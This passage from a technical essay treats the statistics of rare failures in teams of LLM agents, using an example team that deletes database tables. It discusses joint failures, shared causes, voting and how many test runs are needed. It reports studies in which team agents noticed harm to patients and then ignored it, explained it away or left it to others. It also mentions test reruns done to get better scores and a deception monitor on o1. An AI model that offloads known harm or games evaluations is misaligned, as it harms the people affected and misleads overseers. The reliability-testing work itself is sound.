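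Interaction can amplify or damp the effect of a small change, depending on the model. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, changed only the format in which they described a player's character. This shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against fixed opponents and 75 points against a copy of itself. Playing against a copy also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each condition had 30 runs, which is enough to detect changes this large in ordinary behaviour but far too few to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

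Variability and error rates can also move in opposite directions. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested a round of debate between models on a task that involves inferring unstated attributes. Debate raised the weakest model's accuracy from 46.7% to 53.9%, but it also raised the standard deviation between runs from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

Interaction may also reduce one kind of error without reducing another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that in chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. A tester who tracked only unsupported claims would have concluded that the chain was correcting its mistakes.

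### When different text leads to the same outcome

Textual divergence between rollouts is a weak guide to a scenario's failure rate p when failures are rare, because two rollouts nearly always differ in text but seldom in whether they fail. If p is 1 in 10,000, two independent rollouts have different outcomes in only about 1 in 5,000 pairs, even if no two transcripts ever match.

Differences in what agents write are harmless when they don't affect the outcome. Two coding agents may explain the same backup command in different words, or take different routes to the same final state of the database. A permission check can also make different routes lead to the same outcome by blocking the delete command, whatever argument the agents give for it.

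*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares runs separately on the sequence of tools, the arguments passed to them and the final text. For the database team, the final text matters least. The arguments can matter more than the sequence of tools, because two runs may call the same tools in the same order but delete different tables.

Outcomes can be stable across repeated runs. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs of a data-processing system on each task. With the model Sonnet 4.5, 93% of tasks either passed every time or failed every time, compared with 78% to 79% for two other models. But the stable tasks include the 28% that Sonnet 4.5 failed in all three runs.

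Conversations can be similar in meaning and still lead to different outcomes. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* that when three models held open-ended conversations, the vocabulary kept growing for 1,000 rounds while separate conversations stayed fairly close in meaning. Those conversations had no task and no tools. In the database case, "the table is backed up" and "the table is being backed up" are close in meaning, but a coder who acts on the first when only the second is true can destroy the data.

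### Behaviour that appears only in interaction

Interaction can amplify or damp behaviour that agents already have, and it can also produce behaviour that they rarely or never show alone. *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (Li, Huo and Johnson, 2026) demonstrated this with two identical copies of GPT-2. The copies generated text for 200 rounds, and a program sorted the outputs into categories. At a temperature of 0.01, one category made up about 4% of the output of a copy running alone. When messages went only one way, the category's share rose to about 25% in the receiver's output and stayed near 4% in the sender's. When messages went both ways, it made up a large share of both copies' output.

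The sender's messages almost never belonged to the category, so the receiver wasn't simply imitating them. Extra text from the receiver's own history had little effect. But recorded messages from a third copy had about the same effect as live ones, which suggests that the content of the messages mattered more than live exchange. The order mattered too. GPT-2 gave harmful answers to five scripted questions in one order, but mostly answered "No" when the order was reversed.

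These percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for modern agents, because the GPT-2 copies had only 124 million parameters and no training to follow instructions or avoid harm. The main comparison used 10 random seeds per condition, and the researchers' sorting program produced the category, which isn't a recognised kind of failure. "Absent in isolation" is also a little strong, since the rate in isolation was 4%. Still, the experiment shows that a copy's behaviour alone can be a bad predictor of its behaviour when another copy writes part of its input.

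### Diffusion of responsibility

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example with current models. The researchers asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all using the same model, and typically ran each setup about 30 times.

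With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another, even with the same model.

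The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. By this measure, those three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

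That figure probably warrants some caution because another model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence from the transcript for every label. The link was also weaker on the news task, where it was consistent for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic.

The attempted remedies are just as informative for the database team, which relies on a reviewer. A group chat didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did peer review, even when reviewers were instructed to focus on safety. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one coder responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any file.

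*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found a similar problem among agents that served different users but shared a computing budget. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a team lead improved the Claude teams' results at every size.

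Suppose a failure needs three lapses, and the reviewer misses the problem half the time instead of 2% of the time because it assumes that the planner has already checked the backups. The failure rate becomes 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 5,000. That is 25 times the earlier rate and twice the owner's limit, even though the planner and coder are no worse than before.

### Why tests of single agents can't bound the team's rate

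Tests of the coder alone leave out the planner's mistakes. Suppose the coder deletes a table only after reading that a backup exists, but in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts the planner reports a backup as finished when it has only been scheduled. If the coder then deletes the table in half of those cases, the team's failure rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the owner's limit. Even a million separate tests of each agent would not reveal this problem, because the planner can't delete tables and the coder makes no mistakes when its instructions are true.

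*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a general version of this point by constructing two agents that are safe on every input alone but unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives another proof for cases where a forbidden result requires a combination of capabilities that neither agent has by itself. Both are existence proofs, so they rule out a guarantee based only on separate tests but don't establish how often real teams fail in this way.

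Feeding the coder recorded messages from real team rollouts would be better than inventing its inputs, and the GPT-2 experiment suggests that recordings can reproduce some effects of interaction. But a false backup report that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 recordings. A recorded planner also can't respond if the coder asks whether the backup has finished.

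*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tells organisations that deploy multi-agent systems to look for behaviour that emerges between agents, even if each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says these failures often take time to develop, and recommends running all the agents together over many rounds in conditions close to real use. For the database team, that means running full 120-turn rollouts, because a false report in turn 5 may do no damage until the coder acts on it in turn 90.

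## Calculating the team's failure rate from tests of its members

Testing each agent separately and calculating the team's failure rate from the results can cost much less than counting rare failures in full rollouts. Suppose again that the database team loses a table only if the planner, the coder and the reviewer all lapse, and that each lapses 2% of the time. Testing one agent costs about 67 cents, a third of the cost of a full rollout. For about $4,000, the testers can test each agent 2,000 times and see about 40 lapses from each. If the lapses are independent, multiplying the three measured rates estimates the team's failure rate at about 8 in a million, with a standard error of about 27% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.7 million rollouts, costing $3.4 million, to be equally precise.

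However, the calculation's accuracy depends on the assumption that the agents fail independently, and that assumption has been badly wrong in most experiments with language models.

### How the rates combine if failures are independent

Engineers call a system a series if it fails whenever any one of its parts fails. If m agents each fail with probability p, and do so independently, the formula is the same as for at least one failure in m uses of a system:

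failure rate of a series = 1 − (1 − p)^m

For small p, this is roughly m × p, so a team of three agents in series can meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if each agent fails in at most about 1 in 30,000 rollouts.

Redundancy works in the other direction. Suppose three reviewers vote on each deletion and the majority decides. The vote goes wrong if exactly two reviewers are wrong, which can happen in three ways with probability p²(1 − p) each, or if all three are wrong, with probability p³:

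failure rate of two-out-of-three voting = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If a single objection is enough to stop the deletion, the system fails only when all three reviewers miss the problem, with probability p³.

| Failure rate of each agent | Any of three fails | At least two fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 2.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

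Judging by the last column, redundancy appears to reduce failures greatly for little extra effort. Three reviewers that each miss one problem in a hundred would together miss one in a million, and adding two more would reduce this to one in ten billion.

### Why agents fail together

One reason to doubt those figures is that some jobs are harder than others. Suppose one database job in ten has a confusing backup record. Each of three reviewers misses the problem in 10% of these jobs and never in the rest, so each has an overall miss rate of 1%. Even if their errors are independent within every job, all three miss with probability 0.1 × 0.1³, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate in the table.

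Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, trace this argument to Eckhardt and Lee, who developed it for software that separate teams write to the same specification. If q(s) is a reviewer's probability of missing the problem in scenario s, and p is its average, two such reviewers both miss with probability

E[q(s)²] = p² + Var(q(s))

The variance is zero only if every job is equally hard, so in practice the two reviewers miss together more often than p². Reviewers that tend to fail on different jobs would miss together less often, because a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. This is the main argument for using different models.

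Agents may also fail together because something they all depend on breaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. In one of their examples, two pressure sensors share a pipe connection, and if solids plug it, neither sensor detects high pressure.

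In the database case, the root cause might be a backup tool that reports success before the copy is complete. The coupling factor is that all three agents rely on the tool's output, and giving each agent a different model wouldn't change that. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) makes the same point about different models that share a corrupted search index or a faulty tool.

### The beta factor

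K. N. Fleming introduced a simple correction in 1975. It is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). The beta factor, β, is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail at once and that the remaining failures are independent. For three reviewers,

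probability that all three miss ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

Suppose each reviewer misses 1% of problems and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause. The formula gives 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 in 1,000. If the misses were independent, all three reviewers would miss the same problem only 1 time in a million, so the shared cause makes this failure about a thousand times more common. Even ten reviewers would all miss about 1 problem in 1,000, because adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny.

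The effect depends on how the system combines its agents:

| The system fails if | Independent misses | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| any of three reviewers misses | 2.97% | 2.78% |
| at least two miss | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| all three miss | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

In a series system, where any member's error makes the team fail, positive dependence between members' failures slightly lowers the team's failure rate, because several failures in the same rollout count only once. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this result. The same dependence raises the failure rate when the team relies on one member to catch another's error.

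For the database team, with its 2% lapse rates, a β of 0.1 raises the failure rate from 8 in a million to about 1 in 500, or 20 times the owner's limit. The team meets the limit only if β is below about 0.0046, meaning no more than one lapse in about 220 has a shared cause. The $4,000 test can't check this because it produces only about 40 lapses from each agent and tests the agents separately, so it can't show which lapses would have coincided.

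Engineers often set β with a checklist. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the one in IEC 61508, which has 37 questions and gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for a safety system's logic units and between 1% and 10% for its sensors. They also report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary.

Those values are probably far too low for language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander start from an earlier finding that nine model judges from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If n judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ρ here is about 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of faults, this correlation implies a β of about 0.46. With that β, about one problem in 220 would get past all three reviewers if each misses 1%. This estimate of β is rough because it comes from judges that scored text rather than reviewers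 that looked for faults, and Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it is the largest value consistent with the correlation.

Mistakes about this can be enormous. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) considers 11 agents that vote and are each wrong 5% of the time. It concludes that they could meet a target of 3.4 failures in a million even if their errors had a correlation of about 0.99. But its own formula for the system's failure rate is

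ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × (rate under independence)

which gives almost 5% at that correlation. Even a correlation of 0.01 would give at least 1 in 2,000, about 150 times the target.

### How often agents fail together in practice

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports the most direct measurement of how often agents fail together. Pairs of agents worked on retail and financial tasks, with the first agent handing its work to the second, and a program scored each agent's output against fixed rules. In 6,000 tasks with two copies of the same Mistral model, the first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed in 14.6% of tasks, but both failed in 36.3%.

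If the team needed both agents to succeed, multiplying their success rates would have overestimated the team's failure rate as 62% instead of 40%. If one success were enough, multiplying their failure rates would have underestimated the team's failure rate by a factor of 2.5.

That factor is nearly the largest possible. Two agents can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so when the less reliable one fails 39.4% of the time, the joint failure rate can be at most 1/0.394, or about 2.5, times what independence predicts. If the less reliable agent failed 1% of the time, the limit would be 100 times. In a smaller test, a Grok model that failed 1.7% of the time handed its work to a Mistral model that failed 5.9% of the time. Independence predicts about two joint failures in the 1,901 tasks, but there were 33, about 17 times as many. This is again the maximum, because the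 second agent failed every time the first one did.

In a handoff, the second agent may fail because the first gave it bad work. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested agents that received each task separately and never saw each other's output. Their failures still overlapped heavily. For one pair of identical models, both agents failed in 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

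Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association but didn't come close to removing it. With Gemma, a model from another company, both agents failed in 33% of tasks, compared with the 14% expected if their failures were independent. A different model from the same company reduced the association about as much. The researchers tried only one substitute of each kind in the main test, so this comparison offers little guidance for choosing models.

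*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found the same problem at much lower failure rates. The study repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the new study, coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million random inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake.

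Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a group of three that voted failed on 131, a reduction by a factor of about three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million inputs, so an engineer using the formula would have expected a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

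Measuring how often each pair of agents fails together is enough to calculate the failure rate of a team of two, but not of a larger team. Suppose three reviewers each miss 1% of problems, and each pair misses the same problem once in 1,000. All three will miss the same problem once in 1,000 if every pair shares the same misses, or never if each pair shares different ones. The pairwise rates are identical in both cases, so they can't determine how often all three fail together.

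Voting is affected in the opposite direction, with the majority wrong once in 1,000 in the first case and three times in 1,000 in the second. The range can be wider for large groups. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) considers agents with a failure rate of 5.5% and a pairwise correlation of 0.12. A simple shared-cause model gives the group a failure rate of at least 0.7% however many agents vote, but other failure patterns consistent with the same two numbers give as much as 3.1%.

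In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 language models from 21 providers the same open-ended maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%, too low by a factor of 2.5. Using each pair's own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The error grew with the number of language models, from none for two to a factor of 2.5 for all 67.

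Seventeen problems aren't many, so the 95% interval for the joint failure rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key would also make every model "fail" at once, and counting joint failures doesn't separate these errors from blind spots the models share. Still, Chen found a similar pattern in programming, where all 18 models tested failed on the same 5 of 63 problems.

The models failed together much more often when they had no answer options to choose from. When Chen asked science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When he removed the options from 79 of the same questions, all the models got the same 10 wrong. With options, some model will often pick the right one by luck. The database team has no options to guess from, so its joint failures are more likely to resemble those in the open-ended tests.

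### When the vote itself can fail

The formulas so far assume that whatever combines the agents' answers never fails. Tunctürk and colleagues drop this assumption in their system for extracting chemical hazard statements, where three different models read the same page and a program keeps each statement that a majority of them report. If the program fails with probability v, and at least two agents fail with probability Φ, then

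system failure rate = v + (1 − v)Φ

The system's failure rate can't be lower than v, however good the agents are. If the program that counts the database reviewers' votes failed once in 1,000 rollouts, and each failure caused the loss of a table, the system's failure rate would be ten times the owner's limit even with perfect reviewers.

Tunctürk and colleagues calculated a range of failure rates for each agent and then for the system, initially assuming independent agents and a voter that fails once in 1,000 jobs:

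| System | Range of failure rates |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Middle model alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Worst model alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Three models voting | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Three models voting, voter fails 5% of the time | 8.3% to 10.8% |

Voting protected the system against its weakest model but wasn't clearly better than the best model alone. With the less reliable voter, voting also lost most of its advantage over the middle model. Chen likewise found that, on a set of harder questions, majority votes among three models were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. It therefore makes sense to compare a redundant team with its best member rather than its average one.

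When Tunctürk and colleagues instead fitted their model to the actual vote results, the range was 1.2% to 5.0%, somewhat better than the calculation from separate agents. Joint failures were rarer in this case than they would be if the models failed independently, since no runs had two failing models when about three were expected.

This is weak evidence that different models fail independently, let alone that they compensate for each other. The runs covered only nine substances, and repeating the same few scenarios gives much less information than running the same number of different ones. Among the seven substances in the harder group, one model failed on only one and another failed on three. If their failures were unrelated, the chance of no overlap would still be 4/7, or 57%. The ranges in the table are also too narrow, because they reflect uncertainty about prior assumptions but not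 chance variation in the tests. When the researchers counted each substance once, the range for the voting system widened to 4.8–40.7%.

In the only vote that failed, one model's call was lost to a server error. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them omitted a hazard statement. The formula had no term for a vote with two members.

### When composition gives a usable bound

If agents work in series, so that any one agent's failure makes the team fail, the team's failure rate is at most the sum of the agents' separate rates, however their failures depend on one another. For example, if each of three agents fails in at most 1 in 30,000 rollouts on inputs like those it receives in the team, the team fails in at most 1 in 10,000.

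Testing the three agents separately costs about three times as much as testing the team directly. Each agent's failure rate has to be a third of the team's limit, so confirming it takes about three times as many tests. Each test costs a third as much, so testing one agent costs about as much as testing the whole team, and there are three agents to test. The approach makes sense mainly if the same agent works in many teams, or if one member is a simple program whose reliability the testers can establish in another way.

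However the failures of redundant agents depend on each other, the team's failure rate is at most the lowest of the agents' separate failure rates. In the database case that upper bound is 2%, or 200 times the owner's limit. Composition needs few tests here only because it assumes the agents fail independently. Without that assumption, it gives almost no information about the team's failure rate.

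Measured joint failures can fill part of the gap. The probability that all three agents lapse always equals

P(planner lapses) × P(coder lapses, given that the planner did) × P(reviewer lapses, given that both did)

This calculation doesn't assume that the agents fail independently. But the second and third factors have to be measured in situations where the earlier agents actually failed, because an invented bad plan may be easier to spot than a real one.

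Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a more general method. It takes the measured rates at which groups of agents succeed together, allows for sampling error, and finds the worst pattern of dependence between agents that is consistent with those rates. They applied it to four agents on 717 tasks, in which all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Using data from only single agents and pairs, the method could guarantee a success rate of just 24.6%. Adding groups of three raised this to 41.2%. Counting the tasks in which all four succeeded would have guaranteed about 50%, so direct counting is better when complete runs are available.

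Fitting a model of the dependence and relying on its estimate is riskier. In a simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a standard model that matched every pairwise rate but not the true joint rate. Its 95% lower bound on reliability was below the true reliability in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000. The bound failed more often with more tasks because the extra data made it more precise without correcting the model's error.

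Composition is more dependable for rejecting a system than for approving one. If any part whose failure alone loses a table, such as the program that counts votes, fails more often than the owner allows, the testers can reject the design without running a full rollout. They can also use the formulas to find which part to improve first.

To show that a redundant team is safe enough, testers generally need to run the whole system. Tests of its members miss failures created by interaction, such as a reviewer checking less carefully because it assumes the planner has checked, and a formula leaves out any way of failing that its author didn't think of. For the database team, testers would also have to check that no more than about one lapse in 220 has a shared cause. That would take tens of thousands of joint tests in which all three agents face the same job, and each would use about as many resources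 as a full rollout.

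## How many independent rollouts are needed

How many full rollouts the database team's testers need depends on what the owner wants to know. Showing that the failure rate p is below 1 in 10,000 can take 30,000 rollouts, while measuring it to within about 10% takes a million.

These calculations assume that the rollouts are independent, that they come from normal use, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Broadwater, who applies the same model to repeated prompts, warns that correlated outputs can make the model's margins of error too small.

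### The bound after zero failures

As before, n independent rollouts all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean test is unlikely when p is high, so it counts as evidence against high values of p. By convention, testers rule out every rate that would have given a clean test less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left standing solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small,

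n ≈ 3/p, or equivalently p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the owner's limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact formula gives 29,956 rollouts, which would cost about $60,000. Testing against a limit of 1 in 100,000 would cost about ten times as much.

A small test leaves the true rate very uncertain. *REIN* (2026) applies the formula in reverse, to maths problems that a model never solved in a few attempts. Eight misses in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, and 64 misses with a rate as high as 4.6%.

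The 95% confidence level means that if p is at or above the limit, a test of 29,956 rollouts will have no failures at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that p is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the testers believed beforehand. Changing the confidence level changes the number of clean rollouts needed only modestly, to 46,050 at 99% and 23,025 at 90%. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses 90% confidence and a much looser limit of 5% for a simulated robot, so it needs only about 45 clean episodes.

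### Exact bounds when some rollouts fail

With k failures in n rollouts, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have exactly a 5% chance:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.05

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n rollouts fail. When k = 0, the sum has one term and the equation becomes the one for a clean test. The table compares this bound with the normal approximation in most introductory textbooks, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate.

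| Failures seen | Exact 95% bound | Normal approximation | Rollouts needed to meet the owner's limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0 | 29,956 | $60,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 2.6/n | about 47,400 | $95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 4.3/n | about 63,000 | $126,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 15.2/n | about 170,000 | $339,000 |

When a test has no failures, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of zero, even if the test had only one rollout. It estimates the standard error from the observed rate, so an observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. The approximation also assumes that the failure count follows a symmetrical bell curve. If the team's true rate is 1 in 10,000, the count in 30,000 rollouts averages three and can't go below zero, so its distribution is lopsided. The normal bound from such a test falls below the true rate about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

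Some general-purpose bounds have the opposite fault and require more rollouts than necessary. *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, by Zhang and Kang, gives two such bounds for agent risks. The first, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(2/0.05)/2n) to the failure rate observed in n rollouts. Reducing that term to 1 in 10,000 would take the database team about 184 million rollouts, at a cost of $369 million. The bound is valid, but it requires this many because it allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, and the variance of a rare failure is close to zero. The second, the empirical Bernstein bound, uses the observed variance and needs about 123,000 rollouts without a failure. That is still four times the exact number, so there is no reason to use either bound for a simple count of failures.

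### Planning a test that a good system can pass

A zero-failure test is the cheapest way to show that a system meets the limit, but it's also the test that an acceptable system is most likely to fail by chance. Suppose the database team really fails in 1 of 20,000 rollouts, half the owner's limit. It has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 rollouts without a failure, so the testers would probably spend $60,000 and then be unable to approve a system that meets the limit.

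They can improve those odds by running a longer test and deciding in advance to allow one or two failures. Under each plan below, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Rollouts | Passes if p is 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 87% | 97% |

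If the testers expect p to be about a tenth of the limit, allowing one failure is probably worth the extra $35,000. If they expect it to be half the limit, none of these plans gives them a good chance of passing. An 80% chance would take about 194,000 rollouts with 12 failures allowed, which would cost $389,000. Cheaper testing is therefore one reason to build a system whose failure rate is well below the limit.

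### Why testers can't stop when the result looks good

The exact bound is valid only if the testers fix the number of rollouts beforehand. Suppose they plan the zero-failure test, see one failure, and extend the test to 47,400 rollouts, where one failure would be acceptable. A system exactly at the limit passes the original test 5% of the time and the extended test another 2.6%, so the real error rate is 7.6%. Extending again to 63,000 rollouts raises it to 9.4%. If the testers could keep extending the test indefinitely, such a system would be certain to pass eventually.

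Rerunning the whole test is worse. A system whose failure rate is at the limit has a 23% chance of at least one clean result in five attempts. According to Fortune (2026), rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get better scores is a known practice in the AI industry.

Testers can't wrongly approve a system by abandoning a test early. *CORE-RL* recommends adding episodes only while early results suggest that the system can still pass. This saves money on systems that are unlikely to pass, but if the testers also use the results to choose the final number of episodes, they can't report the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound.

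Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, solves the problem by keeping a running score. The testers pick two rates, for example the limit p0 = 1 in 10,000 and a good rate p1 = 1 in 100,000. After n rollouts with k failures, they compute how much more probable the results are under p1 than under p0:

L = (p1/p0)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^n

The testers approve the system if L reaches 20 and reject it if L falls to 1/5. L behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each rollout will have no failure. If the true failure rate is p0, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20. If the true rate is higher, the bets are unfavourable and the chance is lower. The testers can therefore check L after every rollout and approve a system with a failure rate of p0 or higher at most 5% of the time. By the same argument,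 they reject a system with rate p1 at most 20% of the time.

For the database team, a run without failures reaches 20 after about 33,300 rollouts, which costs about $6,700 more than the fixed test. Each failure adds about 25,600 rollouts to the number needed to reach 20. A failure in the first 7,700 rollouts ends the test at once, so the test would usually reject a system that fails once in 1,000 rollouts after about $2,000 of testing. The fixed test doesn't stop early unless the testers add a rule for it.

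Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish Wald's test, which has a stopping rule fixed in advance, from newer betting methods that remain valid however the testers decide to stop. They prove that a well-chosen bet reproduces Wald's test exactly, so against a known alternative the betting method needs no more rollouts. Their version also works when rollouts aren't independent, as long as an unacceptable system's chance of failure on the next rollout, given everything that has happened so far, is never below the limit.

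A confidence sequence applies this idea to a bound instead of a verdict. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout the test, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one planned moment. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds a confidence sequence by dividing the 5% error among all possible looks, giving later looks smaller and smaller shares so that the total never exceeds 5%. Dividing the error this way also works with exact bounds. If the database testers plan two looks and give each 2.5%, a first look with no failures needs 36,887 rollouts.

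Many published confidence sequences are too wide for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality and stops sampling once the whole interval is above or below the permitted rate. If the permitted rate were 1 in 10,000, sampling would stop after about 350 million rollouts without a failure. Testers would do much better to run the betting test against every candidate rate at once and keep the rates it hasn't ruled out.

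### Estimating the rate itself

An owner who wants to budget for lost tables needs an estimate of p and not only a ceiling. The standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing it by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. The expected number of failures is np, so this requires about n = 100/p rollouts. At the owner's limit, that is a million rollouts, as many runs as the company makes in a year, and would cost $2 million. If p were 1 in 100,000, the same precision would cost $20 million.

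Testers don't know the failure rate p in advance, so they can't calculate n, the number of rollouts they need. They can instead run rollouts until they have seen 100 failures, which gives roughly the same relative error whatever p is. Letting the results decide when to stop is legitimate here because the rule doesn't favour good results over bad ones.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a case in which direct sampling worked well. OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of them, or about 170, which gives a relative error of about 8%. At the database owner's limit of 1 in 10,000, the same number of rollouts would produce about ten failures and a relative error of 32%. With ten failures, an exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs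 from 1 in 20,900 to 1 in 5,400, which might be precise enough to decide whether to buy better backups.

### Comparing two systems

Often the owner's question is whether a change helped, for example whether a new reviewer halves the failure rate. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Suppose the testers run n rollouts of each system, with true rates p1 and p2. The difference between the observed rates has standard error

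SE = √((p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / n)

They call the difference real if it's more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons between equally good systems. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because a normally distributed estimate lands more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 20% of the time. So p1 − p2 must equal 2.80 SE, and solving for n gives

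n = 7.85 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 rollouts per system, or $188,000 for both. The testers would then expect about 47 failures from the old system and 24 from the new one, enough for the normal approximation to be reasonable. At the owner's limit, detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about 471,000 rollouts per system, or $1.9 million for both.

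Published advice on sample sizes usually concerns much more common events. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-percentage-point improvement in the share of bugs fixed takes about 9 runs of their 500-task benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement takes about 36. Those figures are useful for comparing benchmark scores, but one percentage point is 100 times the database owner's limit.

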